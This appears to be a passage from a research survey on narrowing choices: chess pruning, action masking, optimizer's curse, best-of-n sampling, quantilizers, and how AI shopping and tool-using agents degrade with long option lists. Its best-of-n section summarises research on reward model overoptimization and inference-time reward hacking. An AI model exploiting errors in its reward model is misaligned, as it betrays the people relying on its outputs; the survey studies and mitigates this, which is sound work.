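This reasoning can fail in endgames where every legal move makes a player's position worse, so passing would be best. It can also fail because the quick search may stop just before a threat that a deeper search would have found. Shortening the quick search further saves more time but misses more threats.

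David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured this trade-off on 138 tactical chess problems. They tested quick searches shortened by one, two or three moves, as well as their own method. When the quick search indicates that a position can be skipped, their method first checks with a search one move shallower than usual. It skips positions without this check only further down that branch.

| Quick search shortened by | Positions searched at depth 9 | Solved | Positions searched at depth 10 | Solved |
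|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 1.65 billion | 64 | 11.04 billion | 71 |
| 2 moves | 0.60 billion | 62 | 1.89 billion | 66 |
| 3 moves | 0.27 billion | 53 | 0.86 billion | 65 |
| 3 moves, with the check | 0.45 billion | 60 | 1.45 billion | 71 |

At a depth of nine moves, the most aggressive pruning solved 11 fewer problems than the mildest but did 84% less work, and a program can use that saving to look one move further. At depth 10, the aggressive version solved 65 problems, about as many as the mild version solved at depth 9, with half the work. The version with the check solved 71 problems at depth 10, the same number as the mild version, with 13% of the work. In 100 games with an hour on the clock, it scored 68.5 points against a program that shortened the quick search by two moves.

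This test left out endgames in which a side had only a king and pawns, where passing is most often the best choice. Programs usually switch off null-move pruning in such endgames.

Chess programmers have also tried removing forward pruning. In *Only alphabeta engine*, a thread on a chess programming forum, Laukkanen (2025) asked how strong a program could become with only safe pruning. One programmer replied that removing unsafe pruning from Cfish, a version of Stockfish, had made it 800 Elo points weaker, giving it an expected score of 1% against the original. Another, Richard Delorme, reported that unsafe pruning added about 450 points to his own simple program, with more than half of the gain coming from searching low-ranked moves less deeply.

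These losses appear when both versions have the same time. A programmer quoted in the discussion compared versions at the same depth instead. He recalled that his program was perhaps 200 points stronger without the unsafe methods when searching ten moves ahead, and that this advantage shrank at greater depths. He also said the pruned version of Cfish would win if it could look two or three moves further than the unpruned one.

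IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used no forward pruning. Its designers wanted to guard against simple mistakes, and special hardware let it examine around 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue shows that a program with enough computing power can reach world-champion level without forward pruning. It might have played even better with forward pruning, as one of the forum's programmers argued.

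A program with unlimited time would gain nothing from either form of pruning. Alpha-beta would choose a move exactly as good as the one a full search would find, while forward pruning would sometimes choose a worse one, with no extra depth to compensate. When time is limited, alpha-beta is still free of risk because it never discards the best move. Forward pruning will sometimes discard good moves, so it helps only if the extra depth improves play more than losing those moves harms it.

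How much a pruning rule helps depends on the rest of the program. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020) records new measurements of the pruning rules in Stockfish. One rule, which abandons positions that look too good or too bad to matter, was worth about 50 Elo points, up from about 30 a year and a half earlier. Only the thresholds in its code had changed, and the developer who measured it attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search.

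In Go, a player may have more than 300 legal moves, and programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo narrow the search with a neural network that gives each move a probability of being the right one. The search then spends most of its time on the moves with high probabilities. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. The search can still examine a low-probability move later if the likelier ones turn out badly. With a short time limit it may never reach that move, so it can miss a good move just as forward pruning can, but this risk shrinks as the time limit grows.

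### How few options to examine

A planner with a small budget may do best to ignore nearly all of its options. Suppose a traveller will visit one country and one city in it, and has time to read six reviews. Each country and each city is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to her, and she can find out which by reading its review. A place she hasn't read about is therefore worth 0 on average. If she reads about six countries, she will almost certainly find a good one but must choose a city without knowing its value, and the trip is worth 0.98 on average. If she reads about two countries and two cities in each, the average is 1.36.

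Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, analysed such choices in general. Their planner decides in advance how to spread a fixed number of samples over a large tree, then follows the best path it finds. In most conditions, it does best to examine just two options at each point and use the remaining samples to look further ahead.

The exceptions are planners with fewer than about ten samples and trees in which fewer than about one place in ten is good. A later version of *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* puts the loss from always examining two options at no more than 40%. A planner with only one decision to make should look at more options. For that case, *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) found that a decision-maker with little capacity should examine exactly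 five.

These numbers depend on all the options looking alike beforehand. A traveller who has not read about any of the countries loses little by ignoring most of them. But in chess, only one move may avoid checkmate, and a player who examined two moves at random would usually miss it. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe expect that planners who already prefer some options could narrow the list even further, which is reasonable if the planners' preferences are accurate.

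### Masking invalid actions during learning

Extra options also slow an agent down when it has to learn which ones are good. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. It wastes a trial whenever it picks an action that does nothing, such as walking into a wall. Strategy games can have very many such actions. In the video game Dota 2, the full list of actions has 1,837,080 entries, most of them invalid at any given moment.

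Designers often deal with this through action masking, which sets the probability of invalid actions to zero. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain how it works. The agent's neural network gives each action a a score $l_a$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_k e^{l_k}}.$$

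If four actions all score 1, each has a probability of 0.25. If the third is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability becomes practically zero, and the other three each rise to a third.

The mask also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the agent tries the first action and gets a reward of 1. Without a mask, learning pushes the four scores by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the mask, it pushes them by 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the agent learns nothing about the masked third action. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is still a correct way to improve the agent's choices among the remaining actions.

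They then tested masking in a simple strategy game, where the agent had to gather resources on square maps of four sizes. Its first decision was which square to give an order to, and usually only two squares held a unit it could command. On the smallest map, a random choice was valid one time in eight. On the largest, it was valid about one time in 300. Some agents had a mask over the invalid squares. Others could choose any square but lost points for invalid actions, and Huang and Ontañón tried three sizes of penalty as well as no penalty. The table gives average scores at the end of training, where 40 counts as solving the task:

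| Map | With a mask | Best result with penalties or none | Trained with a mask, then tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents solved every map after 9% to 18% of the training time. Agents without a mask learned almost nothing on the three larger maps. Agents given the heaviest penalty did badly even on the smallest map, ending with a score of 0, apparently because the penalty discouraged them from trying things.

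Masking invalid actions is as safe as alpha-beta pruning, since an invalid action could never have been the best choice. Both methods help by saving computation. A perfect agent that already knew the rules would do equally well with or without the mask.

The last column shows a drawback of masking that appears later. Agents trained with a mask never learned to avoid the actions it blocked. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask on the largest map, the agents gave orders to squares without a unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. They still scored far more than agents trained with penalties. Even so, a designer who lifts a restriction after training should expect the agent to misuse the options that were blocked.

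### Learning which actions to leave out

A mask requires somebody to know in advance which actions are invalid. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, trained an agent to learn this itself in Zork, a 1970s adventure game played by typing commands. If a player types "climb the tree" where there is no tree, the game replies that there are no trees to climb. A second neural network learned from such replies to predict which commands would fail, and the agent stopped considering those commands.

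The agent can usually learn which commands will fail much faster than it can learn which are good, because a failed command produces an error message immediately, while the reward for a useful one may come many steps later. To avoid discarding good commands, the agent accounted for the uncertainty in each prediction and dropped a command only if even a cautious estimate of its chance of failure was above 60%. Zahavy and colleagues proved that a rule of this form will, with high probability, never discard a useful command. The proof assumes that the chance of failure depends linearly on the features that the network extracts from the text.

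With 1,227 commands to choose from, the agent reached an average score of 16 out of a possible 350, compared with 8.8 for an earlier system that had about 500 commands. When Zahavy and colleagues themselves cut the list to the 131 commands needed to finish the game, the agent scored 39. Doubling the training raised this score to 44 but left the score with the long list at 16.

Learned elimination therefore recovered only part of the performance lost to the extra commands. The comparison also overstates the benefit of a short list, because Zahavy and colleagues took theirs from a tutorial on how to win, so the list itself contained strong hints about what to do. Making a good short list requires knowing something about the task, and some of the improvement comes from that knowledge.

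### Narrowing the choices of large models

A language model writes by choosing one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The 2026 survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* treats each token as an action, so a model such as Llama 3 has about 128,000 options at every step. The survey describes constrained decoding, which works like the mask in the strategy game. When the output must follow a fixed format, the program masks every token that would break the format. This is safe as long as the format allows the right answer.

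Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, removed tokens for a different reason, to keep training stable. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually generate its answers with fast software and calculate the updates with slower, more precise software. The two give slightly different probabilities, and the possible error is largest for unlikely tokens. Over a long answer these errors add up and can ruin the training. Li and colleagues therefore masked every token that was less than about 2.3 millionths as likely as the most likely token.

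Ordinary training of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems soon collapsed, while training with the mask stayed stable. With the mask and another correction for the same mismatch, the model scored 26.55% higher on a mathematics competition than its best score under ordinary training before the collapse.

Masking very unlikely tokens is closer to forward pruning, because one of them could occasionally be the right one. Li and colleagues proved that the loss in expected reward is at most the product of the maximum reward, the length of the answer, and the largest share of probability that the mask removes at any step. They consider that share negligible, but their answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long. At that length, the bound is below the maximum reward only if the masked tokens together have less than about a 1 in 16,000 chance at every step. The stable training is better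 evidence that the mask did little harm.

A language model can also choose the mask for another agent. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model marks the actions that seem relevant to the current goal, and a smaller agent learns by choosing among them. The mask's strength varies during training, so the smaller agent has some freedom to try actions that the language model left out. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI system similarly narrows the actions that people choose from.

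Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a shrinking list of allowed moves in *VAM* to make a language model try chess moves it would otherwise have ignored. Their training method asked the model for eight answers to the same position and compared the rewards, so the model learned nothing if all eight were the same move. The prompt included the list of allowed moves. Whenever the best move was not among the eight answers, the program deleted the proposed moves from the list and asked again, for up to four rounds.

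A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the shrinking list beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it on 10,000 chess puzzles that were not in their training data. Both models also made smaller errors in full games when trained with the list. Unlike the masks in the strategy game, which prevented useless trials, the shrinking list helped by adding variety.

The program could delete moves without losing the best one because Stockfish had already scored every legal move. Few tasks outside games come with a complete list of options and a reliable score for each. Zhang and colleagues note that the method would need approximate scores elsewhere. Those scores could rank a worse move above the best one, and the program could then delete the move that was most important for the model to learn.

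## Longer lists and an imperfect judge

In the chess training with a shrinking list, deleting moves was safe because Stockfish had already scored each one reliably. Most agents choose by scores that contain errors, and every extra option is another chance for an error to rank a bad option first.

Suppose an agent knows that one option is worth 10. It also has n other options, each truly worth 5, but it can only estimate their values. Each estimate, or score, follows a normal distribution around 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and the agent takes the option with the highest score. A noisy option wins only if its score exceeds 10, which is 5/3, or about 1.67, standard deviations above its true value. A single score stays below 10 with probability 0.9522, and all n of them do so with probability 0.9522ⁿ. The expected true value of the agent's choice is therefore

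$$10 \times 0.9522^n + 5 \times (1 - 0.9522^n) = 5 + 5 \times 0.9522^n.$$

| Noisy options | Chance of choosing the reliable option | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 95.2% | 9.76 |
| 10 | 61.3% | 8.06 |
| 20 | 37.6% | 6.88 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 5.04 |

The agent can't detect this from its own scores. As the number of noisy options grows from 1 to 20, the average score of the option it picks rises from 10.06 to 10.95, while the true value falls by almost 3.

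Removing the 20 noisy options would bring the agent's expected value back to 10, but only someone who can identify the reliable option could do that. If the agent's principal kept 10 of the 21 options at random, the reliable one would be among them less than half the time, and the expected value would fall further, to 6.53.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this kind of overestimation and showed that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's score is at least as high as the truly best option's score, since it won, and its true value is no higher. Its score must therefore exceed its true value by at least as much as the best option's score exceeds its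 own, and for the best option that difference averages zero.

The disappointment grows with the length of the list. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. In that case, the longer list makes the forecast less accurate but not the choice worse. A long list leads to worse choices only when the options differ in value and the errors are large enough to hide the difference.

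Smith and Winkler measured this for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The disappointment figures come from a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007); the original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05. Errors that the options share do less harm. If an oil company overestimates how much oil a field contains, every plan for developing it looks too good, but the ranking of the plans may still be right.

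### Discounting noisy scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with what the agent expected beforehand. In the example, an agent that knew all the noisy options were worth 5 would ignore their scores and always choose the option worth 10.

The remedy also works when some of the noisy options really are good. Suppose their true values vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 3 as before. Half of the variance in the scores is then error, so the agent should halve each score's distance from 5. A score of 12 becomes an estimate of 8.5, and only a score above 15 justifies giving up the reliable 10. The table compares this agent with one that takes scores at face value:

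| Noisy options | Scores at face value | Scores discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.83 | 10.01 |
| 20 | 9.19 | 10.13 |
| 100 | 10.32 | 10.53 |

The agent that discounts correctly never does worse with a longer list, so monotonicity holds again. It gives up the reliable option only when another is better on average. The other agent does worse at first as the list grows, then recovers, because the highest of 100 scores usually belongs to an option that is good as well as lucky.

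The right discount is hard to find. Ben-Haim asks where the agent is supposed to get the probabilities, and a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post explaining the remedy, was likewise unsure what prior expectation to use. Another reader pointed out that discounting often leaves the decision unchanged. If every option has the same prior and the same amount of error, all the scores shrink towards the same point and keep their order. Discounting changes the choice only when the agent has reason to trust some scores more than others, as it does here with the reliable 10.

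### Best-of-n sampling

Developers often use best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to the same question and a second model, called a reward model, scores them and picks one. The reward model usually learns to score from people's judgments about which of two answers is better, so it makes mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranked all answers correctly would be an optimal judge for best-of-n. With such a judge, extra answers could do no harm.

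The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge very large numbers of answers was too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then picked answers with a small model and checked the picks with the large one. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell, following the formula

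$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here d measures how far the selected answers depart from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly, from 0.44 at n = 2 to 2.4 at n = 1,000, reaching the peak can take many samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where d is 3.2. Reward models trained on more data gave better results and were harder to over-optimise.

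The optimizer's curse alone does not explain why the true score falls. Gao and colleagues showed that if true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, answers with higher reward model scores are always better on average. More samples then raise the true score, though by less than they raise the reward model's score. For the true score to fall, errors must be larger for bad answers than for good ones, or follow a different distribution, or the scores must be wrong in some other way.

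Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out one such case for questions with a right answer. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few samples, the higher average decides, and more samples help. With many samples, only the most extreme scores matter, and those increasingly belong to wrong answers. If the average scores of right and wrong answers are m apart, and their standard deviations are s apart, the best wrong score catches up with the best right one at roughly

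$$n^\star = e^{m^2/2s^2}.$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 90 samples if the means are 1.5 apart, and at about 3,000 if they are 2 apart. The formula is an approximation and ignores how common right answers are. The example at the start of this section is similar because its best option had the higher mean and no error.

Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores were often more spread out, so the conditions under which extra samples lower accuracy are common. They also tested a rule for stopping early. After at least 32 samples, a program fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring one as the right answers, and stops if the number of samples has passed n*. Where extra samples lowered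 accuracy, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy where more samples kept helping, and it can fail if wrong answers score higher on average.

How many samples a reward model can support also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that grows with

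$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is d² in Gao and colleagues' notation, about log n − 1. Sampling more answers raises K, but once K passes log M the limit stops rising. Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly, since going from 1,000 to a million doubles log M and raises the limit by about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula fitted the results closely.

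Developers can also look for the n at which the true score peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, there is at most one such peak, and gives an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm needs a sample of true scores for calibration, so someone has to judge some answers properly first. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses pessimistic selection, which marks down uncertain scores, and derives bounds that favour it over ordinary best-of-n in the setting it models. This method is close to Smith and Winkler's discount, and it too depends on knowing which scores are unreliable.

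### Quantilizers

An agent that cannot tell which scores are wrong can protect itself by not always choosing the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as those a competent person might take in the same situation. It ranks those actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

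Suppose the trusted distribution contains 100 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 100, and q is 10%. The quantilizer picks one of the ten actions with scores from 91 to 100. The table compares it with an agent that always takes the top score and with one that ignores the scores, first when every score is right and then when the top-scoring action would actually cause a loss:

| Truth about the top action | Takes the top score | 10% quantilizer | Ignores the scores |
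|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 100, as scored | 100 | 95.5 | 50.5 |
| Loses 200 | −200 | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Loses 1,000 | −1,000 | −14.5 | 39.5 |

When the scores are right, the quantilizer averages 4.5 points less than an agent that always takes the top-scored action. When the top action loses 200, the quantilizer does best of the three. However wrong the scores are, a quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution would, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. But ten times a small risk can still be too much, as the last row shows. The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. Ten independent choices would include the bad action at least once 65% of the time. If the trusted distribution contains no very good actions, the quantilizer cannot find one.

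Best-of-n has a similar safeguard when n is small. If the agent draws ten samples from the trusted distribution and takes the one with the highest score, it picks the bad action 9.6% of the time, almost as often as the 10% quantilizer. When all the scores are right, it averages about 91, less than the quantilizer's 95.5. With 1,000 samples it would almost always pick the bad action, so limiting n also limits the damage a wrong score can do.

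Another compromise is soft best-of-n, which picks a sample at random but favours those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at each choice. It helped modestly, but no single setting gave both the most safely completed tasks and the fewest safety-constraint violations under every type of scoring error.

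### A market with too many restaurants

Shopping agents also face long lists, but there the sellers write the descriptions and decide when to reply. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market. Some language models acted for customers who wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as live music, and others acted for restaurants. Each customer's agent searched for restaurants, messaged them, received offers and paid for one. A second version had building contractors instead of restaurants.

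The researchers counted a purchase as useful only if it met all the customer's requirements. The customer's gain was

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where V is the value of a suitable order, set at twice the average price of the requested items, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. Someone whose dishes cost $20 on average would gain $22 from a suitable order at $18, and lose $18 by paying the same price at a restaurant without the live music. Each agent had instructions to get its customer the best result, and customer welfare is the sum of these gains.

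When each agent received the three restaurants that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. The researchers also tested an ordinary text search and varied how many results it returned. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

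Most of the models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but this did not improve its results.

The researchers also tested whether the order of the options affected the agents' choices. The order of search results had little effect on the strongest models, which chose each of three identical businesses about equally often. But agents accepted the first offer to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. This rewards businesses for replying quickly, even when a slower competitor would suit the customer better.

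This suggests that order caused more of the harm than noise did. Random errors in judging offers would not favour whichever came first, and an agent that accepts the first offer has no list of scores from which to pick an inflated one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that with more results, agents write to more unsuitable restaurants, so the early offers are worse and the conversation is more crowded. They also suspect that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 became worse at guessing which restaurants to contact, and errors of judgment could play a part there. The experiment did not separate these causes, but another could hold back all offers until the last had arrived and then show them in random order. If welfare still fell with 100 results, the first-offer habit could not be the explanation.

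If order is the main cause, discounting noisy scores would help little, but making the agent wait for several offers might help a lot. A shorter list would help the customers but not the restaurants left off it.

### Noise and order in newer tests

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) removed the sellers and their timing in *Overwhelmed by Choice*. They gave language models a question and a list of candidate answers, exactly one of which was correct, and varied the length of the list. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 98.5% of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Smaller models did worse, and the accuracy of one fell from 85% with 5 candidates to 9% with 160.

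A longer list also makes a longer prompt, so Lin and colleagues tested the effect of length separately by adding irrelevant text without adding candidates. Up to 7,520 extra tokens changed accuracy by less than 9 percentage points in either direction, much less than the extra candidates did for most models. As the list grew, the models also chose more often from its beginning. With 160 candidates in the diagnosis task, three models chose 46% to 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Numbering the list backwards did not remove the effect, so a preference for small numbers cannot fully explain it.

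Noise probably contributes too. As the list grew, the model's score for the correct answer fell towards that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, and sometimes below it. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to weakening confidence in the correct answer. But the scores are based on probabilities, which must be shared among more candidates on a longer list, so some weakening is expected.

Two remedies each raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 20 percentage points with 160 candidates. One divided the list into small groups, had the model pick a winner from each, and repeated this with the winners. The other combined the model's answers over several random orders. Neither removed an option before the model had considered it, but both took more computation. Asking the model to reason step by step improved its accuracy but didn't fix the decline. That decline matters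 for any agent that must pick from a long list, such as a list of tools.

Experiments with short lists can separate noise from the effect of order more clearly. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents a page of eight products in two rows. In one test, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Agents made fewer mistakes when the price gap was larger, as Smith and Winkler's calculation predicts for noisy estimates. In another test, the researchers shuffled the products, and all three models they examined favoured the top row. Within the rows, GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference, and the effect remained when the agent received a plain data list instead of a picture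 of the page.

The order of a list can determine an agent's choice even when there are only two or three options. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 language models chose among real New York hotels, and five of the weaker ones took the first listing 88% to 100% of the time. The other models' choices depended on price and quality, but in very different proportions. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. The gap isn't necessarily an error by the agent, because the instructions didn't specify how to trade price against quality. But a traveller who cares mostly about price could gain by removing expensive hotels from the list before giving it to a model like Phi-4 Mini.

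In one comparison, people were less sensitive to such things than AI models were. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between pairs of products. For people, seeing a product first changed its chance of being chosen by about 4 percentage points, and labels such as "best seller" changed it by about 10. For some models, the effects of order, price, ratings or labels exceeded 90 points. The difference is large, although the study included few people and the choices were hypothetical.

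### Do people choose worse from long menus?

The best-known evidence that people do better with fewer options is a field experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery store and offered either 24 jams or 6. The large display drew 60% of passing customers and the small one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. Of everyone who passed, about 12% bought jam when the small display was out and fewer than 2% when the large one was.

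Later studies often failed to find this effect. The review of 50 studies described in the first section, by Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010), found an average effect close to zero. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results and found that long menus do cause choice overload when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they are trying to settle on a purchase rather than just browsing.

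The two reviews are compatible if long menus hurt in some of these conditions and help in others. But the conditions came from sorting existing studies, which differ in many other ways, so the evidence for them is weaker than evidence from an experiment that varied each condition directly. The jam study alone is weak evidence about menus in general.

*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) offers a theory of why a long menu might put someone off searching at all. In the theory, a person doesn't know how valuable the options are and wants to minimize their worst possible regret. When there are many similar options, the person fears spending effort on the wrong ones and missing a very valuable one, so they become less willing to start. A recommendation can help by giving them an obvious place to start, without removing any options.

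Most of the shoppers who saw 24 jams in the jam study bought none, so at worst they missed a jar they might have enjoyed. The agents in the simulated market more often made a poor purchase on someone else's behalf. Under the market's formula, the customer loses the full price of an unsuitable order and nothing if the agent doesn't buy, so an agent would have served its customer better by buying nothing than by paying for the wrong meal.

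## Language-model agents given fewer tools

An agent choosing a tool from a long list can make the same kinds of mistakes as one choosing a restaurant or a diagnosis. But it also reads its list of tools before every step of every task, so even a tool it never uses can change what it does.

### How a tool reaches the model

A language model can use a tool only if the text it reads describes the tool. For each tool, the program running the agent sends the model a name, a description and a schema, which specifies the information the tool needs (Caldwell and U, 2026, *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*). To use a weather tool, the model writes the tool's name and a city in a fixed format. The program recognises the format, calls the weather service and adds the reply to the conversation.

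Tool definitions take up space in an agent's prompt. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool*, the definitions for five common workplace services may take up about 55,000 tokens before an agent starts work. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the definitions of 120 tools for managing a cloud network took up more than 166,000 tokens. With that many tools, one model needed over 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its details. As definitions filled more of the prompt, the model also chose the wrong tool more often, and the share of requests for which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

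Model providers can store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it at as little as a tenth of the price. This makes long lists of tool definitions cheaper, but the model still has to find the relevant one.

A tool's definition also hints at the model's job. If the only tool in the prompt looks up the weather, the model may conclude that it is a weather service and should do nothing else.

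### One unnecessary tool

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each with one tool. In each pair, one question needed the tool, such as "What is the current weather in Paris?" The other was a general-knowledge question that the tool could not answer, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The researchers put the general-knowledge questions to six models, with and without the tool, and did not say whether to use it. They then repeated the test with a short instruction that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer.

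| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool | Correct with the tool and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
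| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| **All six** | **98.2%** | **63.5%** | **24.6%** | **88.0%** |

Flash-Lite seldom called the weather tool, so wrong tool calls cannot explain most of its loss. It correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but when it had the tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama's failures look more like selection errors, since it called the tool in three-quarters of the trials even though the tool could not help.

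All the models could still answer from memory, so the tool only added an option. The proof of monotonicity assumes that the agent values its options the same way when the menu changes. Here the new option seems to have changed how some models interpreted their task, and the people asking the questions got fewer answers.

The loss was largest when the tool's function was close to the question. When given a tool for definite integrals, half of the models answered at most about a third of the questions about indefinite integrals. When given a tool for converting units, the median model still answered 91% of the questions about measurement.

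Showing the models what the tool was for did not reliably help. In another version of the test, the conversation already included a question that needed the tool and a successful call to it. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool was added, but they lost 232 others.

The short instruction worked better, recovering about 70% of the overall loss. It made GPT-OSS less likely to use the tool when it was needed, and the model's score on those questions fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on them also fell, from 95.4% to 86.8%. Llama's score rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, so the instruction improved Llama's answers both when the tool was needed and when it wasn't. A developer who can fix the problem with a few sentences doesn't have to remove the tool for users who need it.

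The average of 63.5% depends heavily on the choice of models, since three of the six belong to one family and two of the others lost almost nothing. A model's general ability did not predict its loss. The researchers ran each question only once per condition. They also tested only one tool at a time, so the results don't show what happens when an agent has dozens.

### How many tools to show

With a large collection of tools, developers often let a search program pick a few for each request. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, studied how long that list should be. They pooled 370 functions from a standard test of tool use, many of them near-duplicates, such as three ways of calculating the area of a triangle. For each of 120 requests, a keyword search ranked the functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose exactly one from the top of the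 ranking. The researchers compared lists of fixed length with a small trained program that chose a length for each request:

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Claude chose it when it was there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude chose more accurately from the shorter lists, at 93.1% against 87.1%, but those lists left out the right tool more often. Overall, Claude made 88 right choices with the fixed list of five and 86 with the variable list. The gap in accuracy overstates the benefit of short lists, because they contained the right tool mainly when the request was easy.

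This is clearer in the 23 harder cases, where the search ranked the right tool between second and fifth. Claude chose the right tool 60.9% of the time from the list of five. The variable list included it in only 62.3% of these cases, and Claude chose it in 76.8% of those, or 48% overall. The longer list was better for these requests, despite causing more confusion.

The program learned to keep lists short from a reward based on chance. If a list shows K of N tools, a random list of that length would contain the right one with probability K/N. The program's reward for including the right tool was

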